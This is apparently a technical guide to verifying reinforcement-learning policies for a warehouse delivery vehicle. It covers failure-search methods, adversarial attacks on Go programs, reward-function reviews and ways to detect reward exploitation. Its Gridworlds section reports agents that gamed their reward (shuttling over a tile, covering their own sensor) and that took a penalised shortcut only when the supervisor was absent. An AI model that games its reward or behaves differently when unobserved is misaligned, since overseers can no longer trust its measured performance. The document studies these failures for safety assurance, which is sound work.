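Suppose the delivery vehicle would crash if, over ten timesteps, its sensor made either one error of five standard deviations and no others, or an error of one standard deviation at every timestep. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the ten small errors are about 1,800 times as likely as the single large one. Adaptive stress testing would therefore report the small errors, and developers should fix that weakness first. The ranking may be wrong if the tester misjudges how likely each disturbance is.

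Lee and colleagues applied the method to a prototype aircraft collision avoidance system to find likely near misses. They also describe a version that compares two systems and finds failures that occur in one but not the other. A team could use it after retraining to find situations that the old policy handled and the new one doesn't.

Moss, Lee and colleagues looked for inconsistencies in predicted flight paths in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020). They found more failures than the baseline methods did, and more probable ones. For autonomous cars, *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that a deep RL learner searched more efficiently and found more probable failures than Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that explores branching sequences of choices.

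| Method | What guides the search | What the tester needs | Test systems | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STARLA | Low return, predicted failure and uncertain decisions | Training episodes and the policy's estimates for each action | Cart Pole, Mountain Car | 11% to 32% more failures than random testing |
| INDAGO | Failures predicted from the training log | Scenario and outcome of each training episode | Parking, humanoid, driving | 50% more failures than an earlier predictor-based method |
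| MDPFuzz | Reward and unfamiliar states | A simulator that reports states and rewards | See the tests by Lin and colleagues below | Better or worse than random testing, depending on the task |
| Adaptive stress testing | Likelihood of the disturbances that lead to failure | A probability model of the disturbances | Aircraft and cars | More and likelier failures than baseline methods (flight management) |

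### When reward is a poor guide

Lin and colleagues argue that once a policy is good, reward no longer helps guide the search for failures. In their version of Cart Pole, the agent earns one point for each timestep it keeps the pole up, to a maximum of 500. Every successful run therefore scores 500, whether the pole barely moved or almost fell.

Reward can also mislead a search for failures. In Lunar Lander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, some safe landings in the middle of the tested range earned low rewards, although the failures were elsewhere. In Mountain Car, by contrast, low-reward runs surrounded the failures, so following low rewards led directly to them.

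The paper's own method, Prior Random Testing (PRT), uses the tester's knowledge of what makes a task hard. For each number in the scenario, the tester names the value they expect to be hardest. For Cart Pole, these values are the extremes of position, speed and tilt. For Mountain Car, they are a starting position near the bottom of the valley and zero speed.

PRT then spreads its tests evenly, but reaches the difficult values early. Suppose a number can lie between 0 and 1 and earlier tests used 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The next test uses 1, the value farthest from those already used (0.3 from the nearest), and the one after that uses 0.5. PRT repeats this for each number in the scenario, comparing only with earlier tests that had similar values for the numbers it has already chosen. If the hardest value lies in the middle of the range, a simple formula swaps the edges with the middle. PRT doesn't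 use the results of earlier tests, so the team could write the whole list before running the policy.

Lin and colleagues counted the tests needed to find a first failure, averaged over 20 repetitions.

| Task | Failures in 100,000 random tests | Random testing | PRT | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 226 | 492 | 63 | 2,341 |
| Lunar Lander | 164 | 533 | 70 | 616 |
| Mountain Car | 56 | 2,177 | 444 | 96 |
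| Humanoid | 112 | 1,261 | 525 | 1,268 |

PRT needed between 58% and 87% fewer tests than random testing. In Cart Pole, MDPFuzz needed almost five times as many tests as random testing, which fits the argument about identical rewards. On the humanoid, MDPFuzz's check for unfamiliar states took about 553 seconds per test, so Lin and colleagues had to switch it off.

MDPFuzz did best in Mountain Car, but its figure of 96 excludes the 2,000 passing tests it started with. If a team had to run those tests specially, the total would be close to that of random testing. A team that has run ordinary verification trials would already have them.

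The tester's intuition can also be wrong. In Mountain Car, the failures were some way to the right of the valley's bottom, and PRT took longer to find them because it began in the wrong place. The hardest tests may also miss failures. Gross and colleagues found that a policy can balance a tilted pole and drop a straighter one. Lin and colleagues also found such isolated failures, which PRT reaches only because it eventually spreads its tests over the whole range.

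Verifiers relying on intuition would have been only half right about the delivery vehicle. Its trials near the obstacle mainly exposed a weakness around the unsafe zones. PRT would have been useful there, but the verifiers would have had to measure more than collisions.

### Out-of-date labels and repeated failures

*DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports two problems with earlier evaluations of methods like INDAGO. The first is that if a policy fails in a scenario early in training, the training log still lists that scenario as a failure even if the policy later learns to handle it.

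Xu and colleagues ran the finished policies again on most of the logged scenarios. On the parking task, 71 recorded failures became passes and 20 passes became failures, which lowered the failure rate from 2.6% to 1.4%. Roughly 60% of the recorded failures were out of date. On the driving task, 10% of all labels changed, but more passes became failures than failures became passes. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because the driving simulator does not always produce the same result twice.

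With corrected labels, every predictor scored lower on the parking task, but most scored slightly higher on the driving task. Out-of-date labels therefore make an evaluation unreliable, and they can inflate scores or lower them.

Repeated failures are a more serious problem for the published counts. Several search methods start from scenarios that failed in training and alter them. Earlier evaluations counted a failure as a discovery even when the search had returned one of these scenarios unchanged. In one experiment on the driving task, a genetic search proposed 50 scenarios, and the policy failed in 36.8 of them on average. Of these, 33 were exact copies of failures in the log, so only 3.8 were new.

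Xu and colleagues therefore count only new failures. Their tool, DreamTest, replaces INDAGO's predictor with a world model, a neural network that learns how the simulation responds to each action and how the policy chooses its actions. Given a new scenario, the world model generates several imagined episodes and estimates the chance of failure in each. DreamTest learns from every step of an episode, not only from the starting scenario and the outcome as INDAGO does.

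The table shows the average number of new failures in 50 simulator runs. The DreamTest and rival columns give the best result from any search method, using ten trained models together.

| Task | DreamTest | Best rival predictor | Random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 14.5 | 11.2 | 0.5 |
| Humanoid | 21.5 | 17.6 | at most 4.0 |
| Driving | 12.2 | 6.8 | fewer than 1 |

DreamTest's lead over its best rival on the humanoid task could be due to chance (p = 0.10). No search method was best on every task. DreamTest worked best with hill climbing on the parking task, but on the driving task it did better by ranking 3,000 random scenarios and running the 50 that looked most likely to cause a failure.

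Much of DreamTest's advantage on the driving task comes from imagining the whole episode. When Xu and colleagues removed the imagined episodes but kept what the network had learned, DreamTest's prediction score fell from 0.393 to 0.177. On the humanoid task, the score barely changed, probably because the robot's starting posture largely determines whether it falls.

The comparison is based on the number of simulator runs, not the time taken. Training one world model takes between 20 minutes and an hour, and the best results require ten models. This is worthwhile if each run uses a real robot or a slow simulator, but a team with a fast simulator could run thousands of random trials in the same time.

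The policies in the DreamTest experiments also failed more often than those of Lin and colleagues. Even with corrected labels, they failed in 1.4% of logged parking scenarios, 6.6% of humanoid scenarios and 12.8% of driving scenarios. The experiments don't show how well DreamTest would work on a policy that fails once in 1,000 missions. The log of such a policy might contain very few useful failures. PRT needs no log, so it may suit such a policy better, but neither paper compares the two methods.

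### Strong Go programs with a systematic weakness

KataGo, an open-source Go program that learned largely by playing against itself, is far stronger than the best human players, but it still has rare failures. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) used RL to train an opponent solely to beat KataGo. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

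The adversary won by leading KataGo into positions that the program badly misevaluated, not by playing Go well. Skilled humans learned to do the same without a computer's help. The strategy also worked against other strong Go programs, so the weakness was not specific to one training run.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences: training on positions from known attacks, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some stopped the known attacks, but none held up against newly trained attackers. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the old one.

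A policy can have a high success rate in normal use and still have a large, consistent gap in what it has learned. KataGo had played a vast number of games without correcting its misjudgement, and ordinary games against strong opponents gave little sign of it. In a warehouse delivery vehicle, a weakness of this kind might cause few accidents, because nobody places the obstacles to make the vehicle fail.

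A vehicle retrained on the layouts where a search found failures may still fail on similar layouts, so the verifiers should run a new search after retraining rather than only retest the old layouts.

### How to judge a search

If a search reports twenty failures, they could be twenty separate problems or one problem found twenty times. Biagiola and Tonella measure this by sorting failures into clusters of similar ones. They do it once for the scenarios and once for the policy's path through them, because two very different layouts can lead to the same mistake. They then calculate the share of clusters that a method reached and how evenly its failures are spread, using entropy:

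H = −Σᵢ ηᵢ log₂ ηᵢ,

where ηᵢ is the share of the method's failures in cluster i. Twelve failures spread evenly over four clusters have an entropy of 2. If nine fall in one cluster and one in each of the others, it drops to about 1.2. INDAGO's failures were 78% more diverse by scenario than those of the earlier method, and 74% more diverse by behaviour.

*The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) extends INDAGO by searching for scenarios that are diverse as well as likely to cause failure, according to its predictions. A search with only one goal tends to stay near its first successes. In tests by Lin and colleagues, a method called QD found many failures in Cart Pole but missed those that began with the cart stationary at the far left. It concentrated on altering failures it had already found, and more tests would probably not have helped.

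Diversity scores depend on how many clusters the tester uses, so Xu and colleagues repeated their comparison with every number from 2 to 40. They also concede that clusters are a proxy for separate causes. If a vehicle hits the obstacle sometimes from the left and sometimes from the right, the failures form two clusters, but a single faulty sensor could explain both.

Coverage measures how much of the possible behaviour the tests have exercised. In ordinary software, testers often count the lines of code their tests run. MDPFuzz's equivalent for policies is its measure of unfamiliar states, based on the idea that new behaviour is more likely to contain faults. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2025) repeated the original experiments and added three new test systems and a comparison with random testing. It confirmed that MDPFuzz finds faults but recommended against using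 the tool's coverage model.

Xu and colleagues got a similar result on the parking task, where MDPFuzz found 0.5 new failures on average with the coverage model and 0.7 without it. This is probably because unfamiliar states are not necessarily dangerous. The delivery vehicle could raise its coverage by visiting every empty corner of the floor without ever coming near the obstacle. High coverage is therefore weak evidence that the tests would have found a fault, though low coverage is still a useful warning that they have left something out.

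Mutation testing checks the tests more directly, by deliberately putting faults into a program and seeing whether the tests detect them. *muPRL* (Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) adapts this method to RL, using faults modelled on real mistakes in RL projects. In the paper's experiments, it could distinguish strong test generators from weak ones.

The delivery vehicle's verifiers could ask for a version trained with a collision penalty of 1 point instead of 10. If it scored as well as the normal vehicle in their tests, either the tests were too weak or the change had made no difference to its driving. They would have to compare several vehicles of each kind, because changing only the random seed can produce a different policy. Mutation testing therefore takes a lot of computation, since every fault requires several new training runs. It also shows only that the tests can detect faults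 that somebody thought to insert.

### A count of failures is not a failure rate

Search targets scenarios in which the policy is likely to fail, so a better search would find a higher share of failures even if the robot were no less safe. That share is therefore a poor measure of how often the policy fails in normal operation. With DreamTest, 43% of the proposed humanoid scenarios were new failures, but the same policy failed in only 6.6% of the logged scenarios.

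A search that finds no failures is equally hard to interpret. In the Mountain Car tests by Lin and colleagues, a method called G-Model found no failure in 19 of 20 attempts, each with 100,000 tests, while random testing found one after about 2,177 tests. A team using only G-Model could easily have concluded that the policy was flawless.

One valid mission with 21 timesteps in unsafe zones violates SR2, however unusual the layout. But as with worst-case disturbances, even a hundred collisions found by search would not show that the vehicle exceeds SR3's 10% limit. To show that, the verifiers need to know how often such layouts occur in service, or run trials on layouts sampled in those proportions.

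## How can a reward function be tested before training?

Engineers can review a reward function like any other specification because it is only a few lines of code and exists before training starts. They can work out the return by hand for any mission they can describe. Perturbation tests and failure searches, by contrast, need a trained policy.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes eight sanity checks for such a review. Its general advice is to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". The four tests below overlap with these checks, and the first takes the least effort.

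The delivery vehicle's reward at timestep t, as Imrie and colleagues print it, is

Rₜ = rₜ − cₜ, with rₜ = (Dₜ₋₁ − Dₜ)β,

where D is the distance to the goal and β is a constant. The cost cₜ is −0.1 if the vehicle is in an unsafe zone and −10 if it hits the obstacle.

### Signs and units

The first test applies the formula to single timesteps where the right answer is obvious. If the vehicle hits the obstacle without making progress, the reward should be negative, but the printed formula gives 0 − (−10) = +10. It also gives 0.1 points for each timestep in an unsafe zone, so a vehicle that stood still in one for a whole 500-timestep training episode would earn 50 points.

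The error in the formula is probably a slip of notation and not a bug in the code, because Imrie and colleagues describe the cost as a penalty and collisions rose only slowly during training. The remaining tests use the corrected formula, Rₜ = rₜ + cₜ. Knox and colleagues make a similar slip. They suggest measuring a car's progress by taking the route length remaining now, subtracting the route length remaining one timestep earlier, and dividing the result by the length of the whole route. Over a completed trip, these values add up to −1, but their paper gives 1.

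Distances are in metres and rewards are in points, so a unit check shows that β must be in points per metre. Imrie and colleagues call β a discount factor, but it multiplies progress by the same amount at every timestep. The paper doesn't state β's value, which determines how many metres of progress offset the penalty for a collision.

A reviewer should also look for missing cases. The formula omits timesteps with neither a zone nor a collision, where the cost must be 0. It also doesn't specify whether the cost of a collision inside a zone is 10 points or 10.1.

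A reward function can pass checks like these and still be useless. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which language models write reward functions and revise them after training. In one round on a button-pressing task, all eight candidate reward functions passed one method's verification step. The policy trained with the best candidate succeeded 89% of the time, while the policy trained with the worst never succeeded.

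### Ranking hand-made missions

For the second test, engineers write down a few missions, calculate their returns, rank them by return and compare the ranking with the safety requirements. Suppose β is 1 point per metre, the goal is 3 metres away and later rewards count in full.

| Mission | Progress | Penalties | Return | Safety requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers without entering an unsafe zone | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 | Met |
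| Delivers after 20 timesteps in unsafe zones | 3.0 | −2.0 | **1.0** | Met |
| Delivers after 25 timesteps in unsafe zones | 3.0 | −2.5 | 0.5 | Violates SR2 |
| Stops 10 cm short of the goal | 2.9 | 0 | **2.9** | Failure under SR1 |
| Never moves | 0 | 0 | 0 | Failure under SR1 |
| Hits the obstacle halfway | 1.5 | −10 | −8.5 | Failure under SR1 and SR3 |

The two acceptable missions should have higher returns than the other four. The formula gets seven of these eight comparisons right. In the exception, shown in bold, a vehicle that stops just short of the goal gets almost three times the return of one that delivers its goods within the limits.

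The cause is the way the progress terms add up. Each distance appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so all but the first and last cancel out:

Σₜ (Dₜ₋₁ − Dₜ)β = (D₀ − D_T)β.

The vehicle earns its starting distance from the goal minus its final distance, with no bonus for arriving. If the last 10 cm take two timesteps in an unsafe zone, the vehicle gains 0.1 points and loses 0.2 by covering them, so stopping short gives the higher return. Some of the vehicles that ran out of energy in the internal tests may have stopped near the goal for this reason, but Imrie and colleagues don't report where those vehicles ended up.

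Knox and colleagues found the same weakness in their own progress measure. A car that always stops halfway makes as much progress on average as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, but they would prefer the second car for their own commutes.

Some automated methods include a version of this test. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a method called CARD stores missions from earlier rounds of training and checks whether each new reward function ranks the successes above the failures. Engineers can script missions for the first round, before any have been recorded. The same paper reports two simple scripts for a humanoid robot, one that makes it hop while facing backwards and one that makes it rock in place. These scripts scored at least 75% on a benchmark's own reward functions for walking and crawling. The researchers wrote them after seeing trained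 policies behave strangely, so they already had some idea of what to try.

### Adding up the reward round a loop

The third test checks whether a vehicle can collect reward indefinitely by returning to the same place. Engineers pick a route that ends where it began and add up the rewards along it. If the total is positive, the vehicle can collect more reward by repeating the loop.

The delivery vehicle's reward function passes this test. The vehicle loses the reward it earned for approaching the goal when it moves away again, and any unsafe zone on the route lowers the total. With discounting, the approach counts slightly more than the retreat that follows, so a first lap earns a small net reward. The vehicle would still earn more by approaching the goal once and staying there.

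The formula would fail if it deducted nothing for moving away. A vehicle that drove half a metre forwards and back every 25 timesteps would earn 0.5 points per lap, or 5 points in 250 timesteps, compared with 3 for a delivery.

Designers can rule out such loopholes with potential shaping, which adds hints to a reward function without changing which policies are best. They choose a function Φ that scores each state and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. In a task that ends, Φ has to be zero at the end. If Φ is −β times the distance to the goal, the hint is β(Dₜ₋₁ − γDₜ), which is nearly the vehicle's progress term.

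If the progress term is only a hint, the delivery vehicle's real reward is what remains without it, which is only the penalties. A vehicle that stayed parked outside the unsafe zones would then be optimal. In their first check, Knox and colleagues ask designers to define the real reward and the hints separately, which would have shown that the formula contains no reward for delivering the goods.

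### Exchange rates between harms

The fourth test compares the weights with each other. In the formula, one collision counts the same as 100 timesteps in unsafe zones, which is five times the limit in SR2. The people responsible for the goods and the vehicle should decide whether they agree with that weighting.

The formula applies the same penalty to the twenty-first timestep in the zones as to the twentieth, even though the limit is 20. One mission with 40 timesteps in the zones and one with none therefore receive the same total penalty as two missions with 20 each, although only the first pair includes a violation. A larger penalty from the twenty-first timestep onward would be hard for the policy to learn from, because none of its 48 inputs shows how long the vehicle has already spent in the zones.

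The reward function's trade-off between time in unsafe zones and collision risk may also help explain the vehicle's results near the obstacle. The vehicle spent about eight more timesteps per mission in unsafe zones there than in general verification, which lowered its reward by 0.8 points. Under the formula, an eight-percentage-point increase in collision risk would lower the expected reward by the same amount. A policy that swerved into an unsafe zone to avoid the obstacle would therefore be doing what its reward function encourages.

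Weights also imply an attitude to risk. Knox and colleagues measure it with an indifference point, the probability at which a gamble has the same expected return as a safe alternative. For the delivery vehicle, the safe alternative is to stay parked, which earns 0. With the goal 3 metres away, success earns 3 points and a crash halfway earns −8.5. If q is the probability of a crash, the two options are equal when

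3(1 − q) − 8.5q = 0,

which gives q = 26%. Setting off therefore has a higher expected return than staying parked at any collision risk below 26%, while SR3 allows only 10%. With the goal 1 metre away, the indifference point drops to 9.5%, so the accepted risk depends on the length of the trip, which no requirement mentions.

The obvious way to fix the failure in the second test is to add a bonus for arriving, say 10 points. The reward function then ranks the missions correctly in all eight comparisons. But a successful mission of 3 metres now earns 13 points, which raises the indifference point to about 60%. The developers would have to raise the collision penalty to 118.5 points to bring it back to 10%. One collision would then equal 1,185 timesteps in unsafe zones, more than four whole missions, so they would have to reconsider the zone penalty too. The team should repeat all four tests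 after every change.

Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, so that designers don't have to make up their own rates for trading one outcome against another. Government agencies already do this for small risks of death. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. For the delivery vehicle, a team could add up the cost of repairs, the cost of damaged goods and a dollar value for the risk to the operators who recover the vehicle.

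### What the checks found in published driving research

Knox and colleagues applied their checks to 19 papers on RL for autonomous driving, most of them from leading conferences and journals. They examined ten in detail and could calculate returns for nine. For each of the nine, they compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher return.

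The other two passed that test but failed the one on risk. Knox and colleagues converted each indifference point into the number of kilometres per collision at which driving is worth as much as staying parked. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than that of a drunk American aged 16 or 17. Even under the strictest, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that driver would score higher by driving than by staying parked. The human figures are rough estimates, and one of the nine papers was about a racing game, to which road standards don't apply, but neither point could explain so large a gap.

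Designers may set low crash penalties because a new policy crashes often, and a severe penalty can teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues propose starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves, or starting from a policy that already drives fairly well. Either way, the final reward function should reflect the risk that people actually accept.

The reward functions in at least 13 of the 19 papers also included hints about how to drive, such as rewarding cars for keeping to the centre of the lane. One penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Eight of the ten papers examined in detail used hints, and none of them separated the hints from the real objective.

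Four of the eight checks only give warnings. They look for missing outcomes, outcomes that count twice, tuning by trial and error, and incomplete descriptions of the task. The delivery vehicle's formula leaves out several outcomes, with no term for energy, jolts that could damage the goods, or driving in reverse.

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which also covers autonomous driving, found no comprehensive framework for validating reward functions beyond these manual checks. It considers some of the checks impractical for a domain as complex as driving, because nobody can work through every undesired behaviour by hand. As a first step towards automation, it suggests tools that generate critical driving scenarios. For the delivery vehicle, a search could generate pairs of missions until it finds a pair in which the unacceptable mission has a higher return than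 the acceptable one.

### Rewards tuned by trial and error

All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted their reward functions until the trained car drove satisfactorily. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 RL experts, 92% of whom had designed their latest reward function by trial and error.

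Booth and colleagues studied the consequences in a small grid world where an agent has to spend as much time as possible not hungry. It can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty, so it has to visit the water too. The reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

Some reward functions worked well with one learning algorithm or group of settings and poorly with another. When Booth and colleagues ranked the functions by the performance they produced, the rankings were largely uncorrelated across algorithms and settings. A tuned reward function can therefore be overfitted, working well with the algorithm used for tuning but badly elsewhere.

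They then asked 30 experts to choose an algorithm, its settings and a reward function for the same task. 68% overfitted their reward functions, and 53% wrote one whose best policy differed significantly from what they intended, even in this tiny world. The experts tended to judge each situation by itself, but an RL algorithm adds up rewards over time. If being hungry but not thirsty earns at least as much as being fed, the agent does best by standing at the water and drinking.

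The same mistake is easy to make with the delivery vehicle's zone penalty. At a deduction of 0.1 points per timestep, 30 timesteps in an unsafe zone cancel out the whole reward for a 3-metre delivery, even though the deduction may seem right for a single timestep.

Overfitting matters for safety assurance because an overfitted reward function may stop working when the team changes its learning algorithm. Knox and colleagues accept tuning by trial and error if designers adjust only a separate hint, or if a trained policy's behaviour changes the designers' view of what the task requires.

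### Distances between reward functions

Mathematicians can measure how far apart two reward functions are, but comparing their reward values directly doesn't work. Doubling every reward changes the values a lot without changing which policies are best. Two functions with tiny rewards of opposite sign have similar values but rank policies in opposite orders.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that avoid this problem in three steps:

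1. Remove differences that don't affect the ranking of policies, such as potential shaping. One way is to replace R with c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)], where S′ is the next state and V is the expected return from a state under some fixed policy, such as random moves.
2. Divide the result by its overall size n, which removes differences of scale: s(R) = c(R) / n(c(R)).
3. Measure the distance between the two standardised functions: d(R₁, R₂) = m(s(R₁), s(R₂)), where m is an ordinary measure of distance.

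The distance is zero exactly when both reward functions rank all policies in the same order. When it isn't zero, it limits the damage from using the wrong one. Let J₁(π) be a policy's expected return under R₁. If R₂ ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁, then

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂),

where U is a constant. A team that trusts R₁ but trains with R₂ therefore knows that a small distance means a small loss. Skalse and colleagues also prove a lower bound, so a large distance means that some change of policy would look like an improvement under R₂ but cause a real loss under R₁.

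An older distance, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), also removes potential shaping and scale. The distance is then √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two standardised functions. Computing EPIC doesn't require knowing how the environment responds to actions, but Skalse and colleagues show that it can't guarantee the limit above. They compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. EPIC's correlation with the actual loss was 0.778, against 0.856 for a comparable STARC distance.

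Neither kind of distance can yet be used to set a pass limit. On a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated the STARC distance between a reward function and a copy that differed only by potential shaping. The true distance was 0, but the estimate was about 0.90. For an exactly reversed function, the estimate was 1.71. The estimates ranked the functions correctly, but their absolute values had little meaning. The proofs also assume a finite number of states, while the delivery vehicle's sensor readings are continuous.

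The larger obstacle is that both distances need a trusted reward function to compare against, and a team that had one could train with it. Even then, a distance of zero would show only that the new function is equivalent to the reference, including any mistakes in it. For example, the two scripts exploited the walking and crawling rewards that serve as references in their benchmark. Distances are more useful for checking changes, such as whether a rewritten version of an approved reward function still ranks policies in the same order.

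### Checking rewards against human rankings

People who can't write a reward function can often say which of two missions they prefer. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn such judgements into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. It compares a person's ranking of episodes with the ranking by return:

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)).

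P is the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only in the reward function's ranking, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The score runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. It can be computed without a reference reward function.

For the delivery vehicle's eight comparisons, P is 7 and Q is 1, so the score is 0.75. The arrival bonus would raise the score to 1, but it would also raise the accepted collision risk to about 60%. Ranking single missions can't reveal that problem, so Muslimani and colleagues also allow gambles in the ranking. In their driving example, a safe trip earns 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A gamble with a 90% chance of a safe trip and a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of 4, so it ranks above staying parked. Most people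 would rather stay parked, and this one disagreement in six pairs gives a score of 0.67.

An overall score can also hide a serious error among many harmless pairs. With 100 pairs and one disagreement, the score is 0.98, even if the disagreement is over a crash. A safety team should therefore list the pairs that the reward function must get right, whatever the overall score.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 RL practitioners, who chose between pairs of reward functions for the same hungry-and-thirsty grid world. They picked the better function 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% of the time with it. The coefficient's scores were nearly the same with 12 ranked episodes as with 1,200, though only in this small world. The rankings came from the task's own performance measure instead of a person, so the study doesn't show how well the method works when human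 judgements are inconsistent.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up that used real human preferences. Another 11 practitioners set the eight weights of a reward function for landing a simulated spacecraft. Six of them saw the coefficient after each change, and the policies trained with their final reward functions landed on the pad 63% of the time. The other five saw only the returns, and the policies trained with their reward functions succeeded 20% of the time. The standard error for that group was also 20 percentage points, so one of the five reward functions must have worked almost perfectly and the others hardly at all. The difference between the groups was statistically significant but rests on very few people. Those who saw the coefficient still adjusted their weights 44 times on average.

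The same paper also trains reward functions automatically to maximise a version of the coefficient. A team that does this needs new rankings to test the resulting reward function.

### Reward reports

An assessor who later reads the assurance case needs to know why the reward function was designed as it was. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proposes a document that records what a system optimises and the assumptions behind it. Designers update the document whenever the system changes. It complements datasheets, which describe datasets, and model cards, which describe trained models.

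In AMLAS-RL, the natural place for a reward report is the Stage 4 development log, which must already include the reward function and any separate cost function. For the delivery vehicle, the report could contain:

- the formula with its signs, units and the value of β
- the discount factor, the length of a timestep and the conditions that end an episode
- the reason for each weight, and who agreed to the exchange rates
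- the hand-made missions with their returns and the ranking they should have
- every change to the formula, with its reason and the repeated test results

Researchers often don't fully report basics such as the reward function, discount factor, timestep and ending conditions. Only one of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined in detail described all four thoroughly.

A report should also list conditions that would make the reward function out of date. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) points out that reward design assumes a stable environment that matches the real one. For example, the collision term measures the distance to a single obstacle. If warehouse staff start leaving a second obstacle on the floor, the vehicle could drive into it without losing a point.

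## How can you tell that a trained policy is exploiting its reward?

A policy can earn a high return by exploiting its reward, so a high return doesn't show that the policy does the task. Reviewing the reward function before training catches the errors the reviewer thinks of, but the policy may learn to exploit others. To detect those, testers have to score the trained policy on a measure that wasn't used to train it.

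### A second score that training never sees

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) gave an early and clear statement of this idea. It describes small worlds, on grids of at most 10 by 10 cells, that each have a reward function and a performance function. The agent learns from the reward function but never observes the performance function, which captures what the designers want. In some worlds the two functions differ on purpose, to imitate a misspecified reward.

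In the boat race, for example, the agent should sail clockwise round a track. It earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the right direction, while the hidden score is its clockwise movement minus its anticlockwise movement. An agent that moves back and forth over one arrow tile earns as much as one that completes laps, but its hidden score stays near zero.

Leike and colleagues trained two common algorithms in each world for a million timesteps, with 20 seeds. Both algorithms learned to shuttle back and forth, and in three other worlds they also earned high rewards but scored poorly on the hidden measure. The researchers discarded the worst quarter of the runs. This would invalidate a test of training brittleness, but it matters less here because the exploits appeared in the runs they kept.

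The hidden measure needs a source of information separate from the agent's observations. In another world, the agent should water tomato plants, and it earns reward for every plant that looks watered. If it puts a bucket over its head, all the plants look watered, so it stays under the bucket while they dry out. A tester who relied on the agent's observations would also count the dry plants as watered. For the delivery vehicle, testers should therefore measure collisions and time in unsafe zones from the simulator's record of positions, not from the vehicle's range sensors. On a real floor, a ceiling camera could record the positions.

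In a third test environment, the agent loses 30 points for taking a shortcut, but only when a supervisor is present. Both algorithms learned to take the shortcut whenever the supervisor was away. Leike and colleagues compare this with the diesel cars that behaved differently during emissions tests. The delivery vehicle could learn something similar if it trained on a real floor with an operator always beside the track, because its obstacle sensors would detect the operator. Testers could check for this by repeating the same layouts with nobody there.

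A safety team shouldn't copy the way each of the performance functions combines safety and success in a single number, because an agent that does nothing can then score lower than one that reaches the goal unsafely. SR1, SR2 and SR3 separate these outcomes.

### Reward against requirements, checkpoint by checkpoint

A single test at the end of training shows whether a policy meets its requirements, but not whether more training was helping or hurting. To find out, developers can run frozen copies of the policy from different points in training, called checkpoints, on the same layouts and plot each checkpoint's return alongside how well it meets each requirement.

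The figures below are invented. They assume the delivery vehicle's corrected reward formula, with β again at 1 point per metre.

| Training episodes | Mean progress | Mean return | Reached goal | Mean timesteps in unsafe zones | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5 m | −0.2 | 35% | 8 | 9% |
| 200 | 2.3 m | 0.6 | 62% | 12 | 5% |
| 300 | 2.5 m | 0.8 | 64% | 14 | 3% |
| 400 | 2.4 m | 1.7 | **48%** | 5 | 2% |
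| 500 | 2.5 m | 1.9 | **41%** | 4 | 2% |

Up to episode 300, the return and the success rate rise together. After that, the return more than doubles while the success rate falls below the 60% that SR1 requires. The vehicle has learned to stop just short of a goal surrounded by unsafe zones and keep almost all its points. Collisions and time in the zones also fall, so a team that plotted only those two measures would see only improvement.

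The developers could deploy the checkpoint from episode 300, which meets SR1 and SR3. But the reward function would still favour stopping short, and the policy might learn to do this earlier in the next training run. Once the developers have used a hidden measure to choose a checkpoint, that measure is no longer an independent test of it, so the verifiers need new layouts and ideally a measure that the developers didn't use for the choice.

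### Stronger policies, worse results

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied this kind of divergence in four simulated environments. They wrote nine flawed reward functions, trained policies on them, and scored each policy on the objective its reward was supposed to represent. In their main experiment, they varied the size of the policy's neural network by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

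| Environment | True objective | Flawed rewards | True objective fell | Fell abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | Short commutes, little acceleration | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Pandemic response | Balance of health, economic and political costs | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Riverraid (video game) | Points and smooth movement | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Insulin dosing | Low expected cost of treatment | 1 | 1 | 0 |

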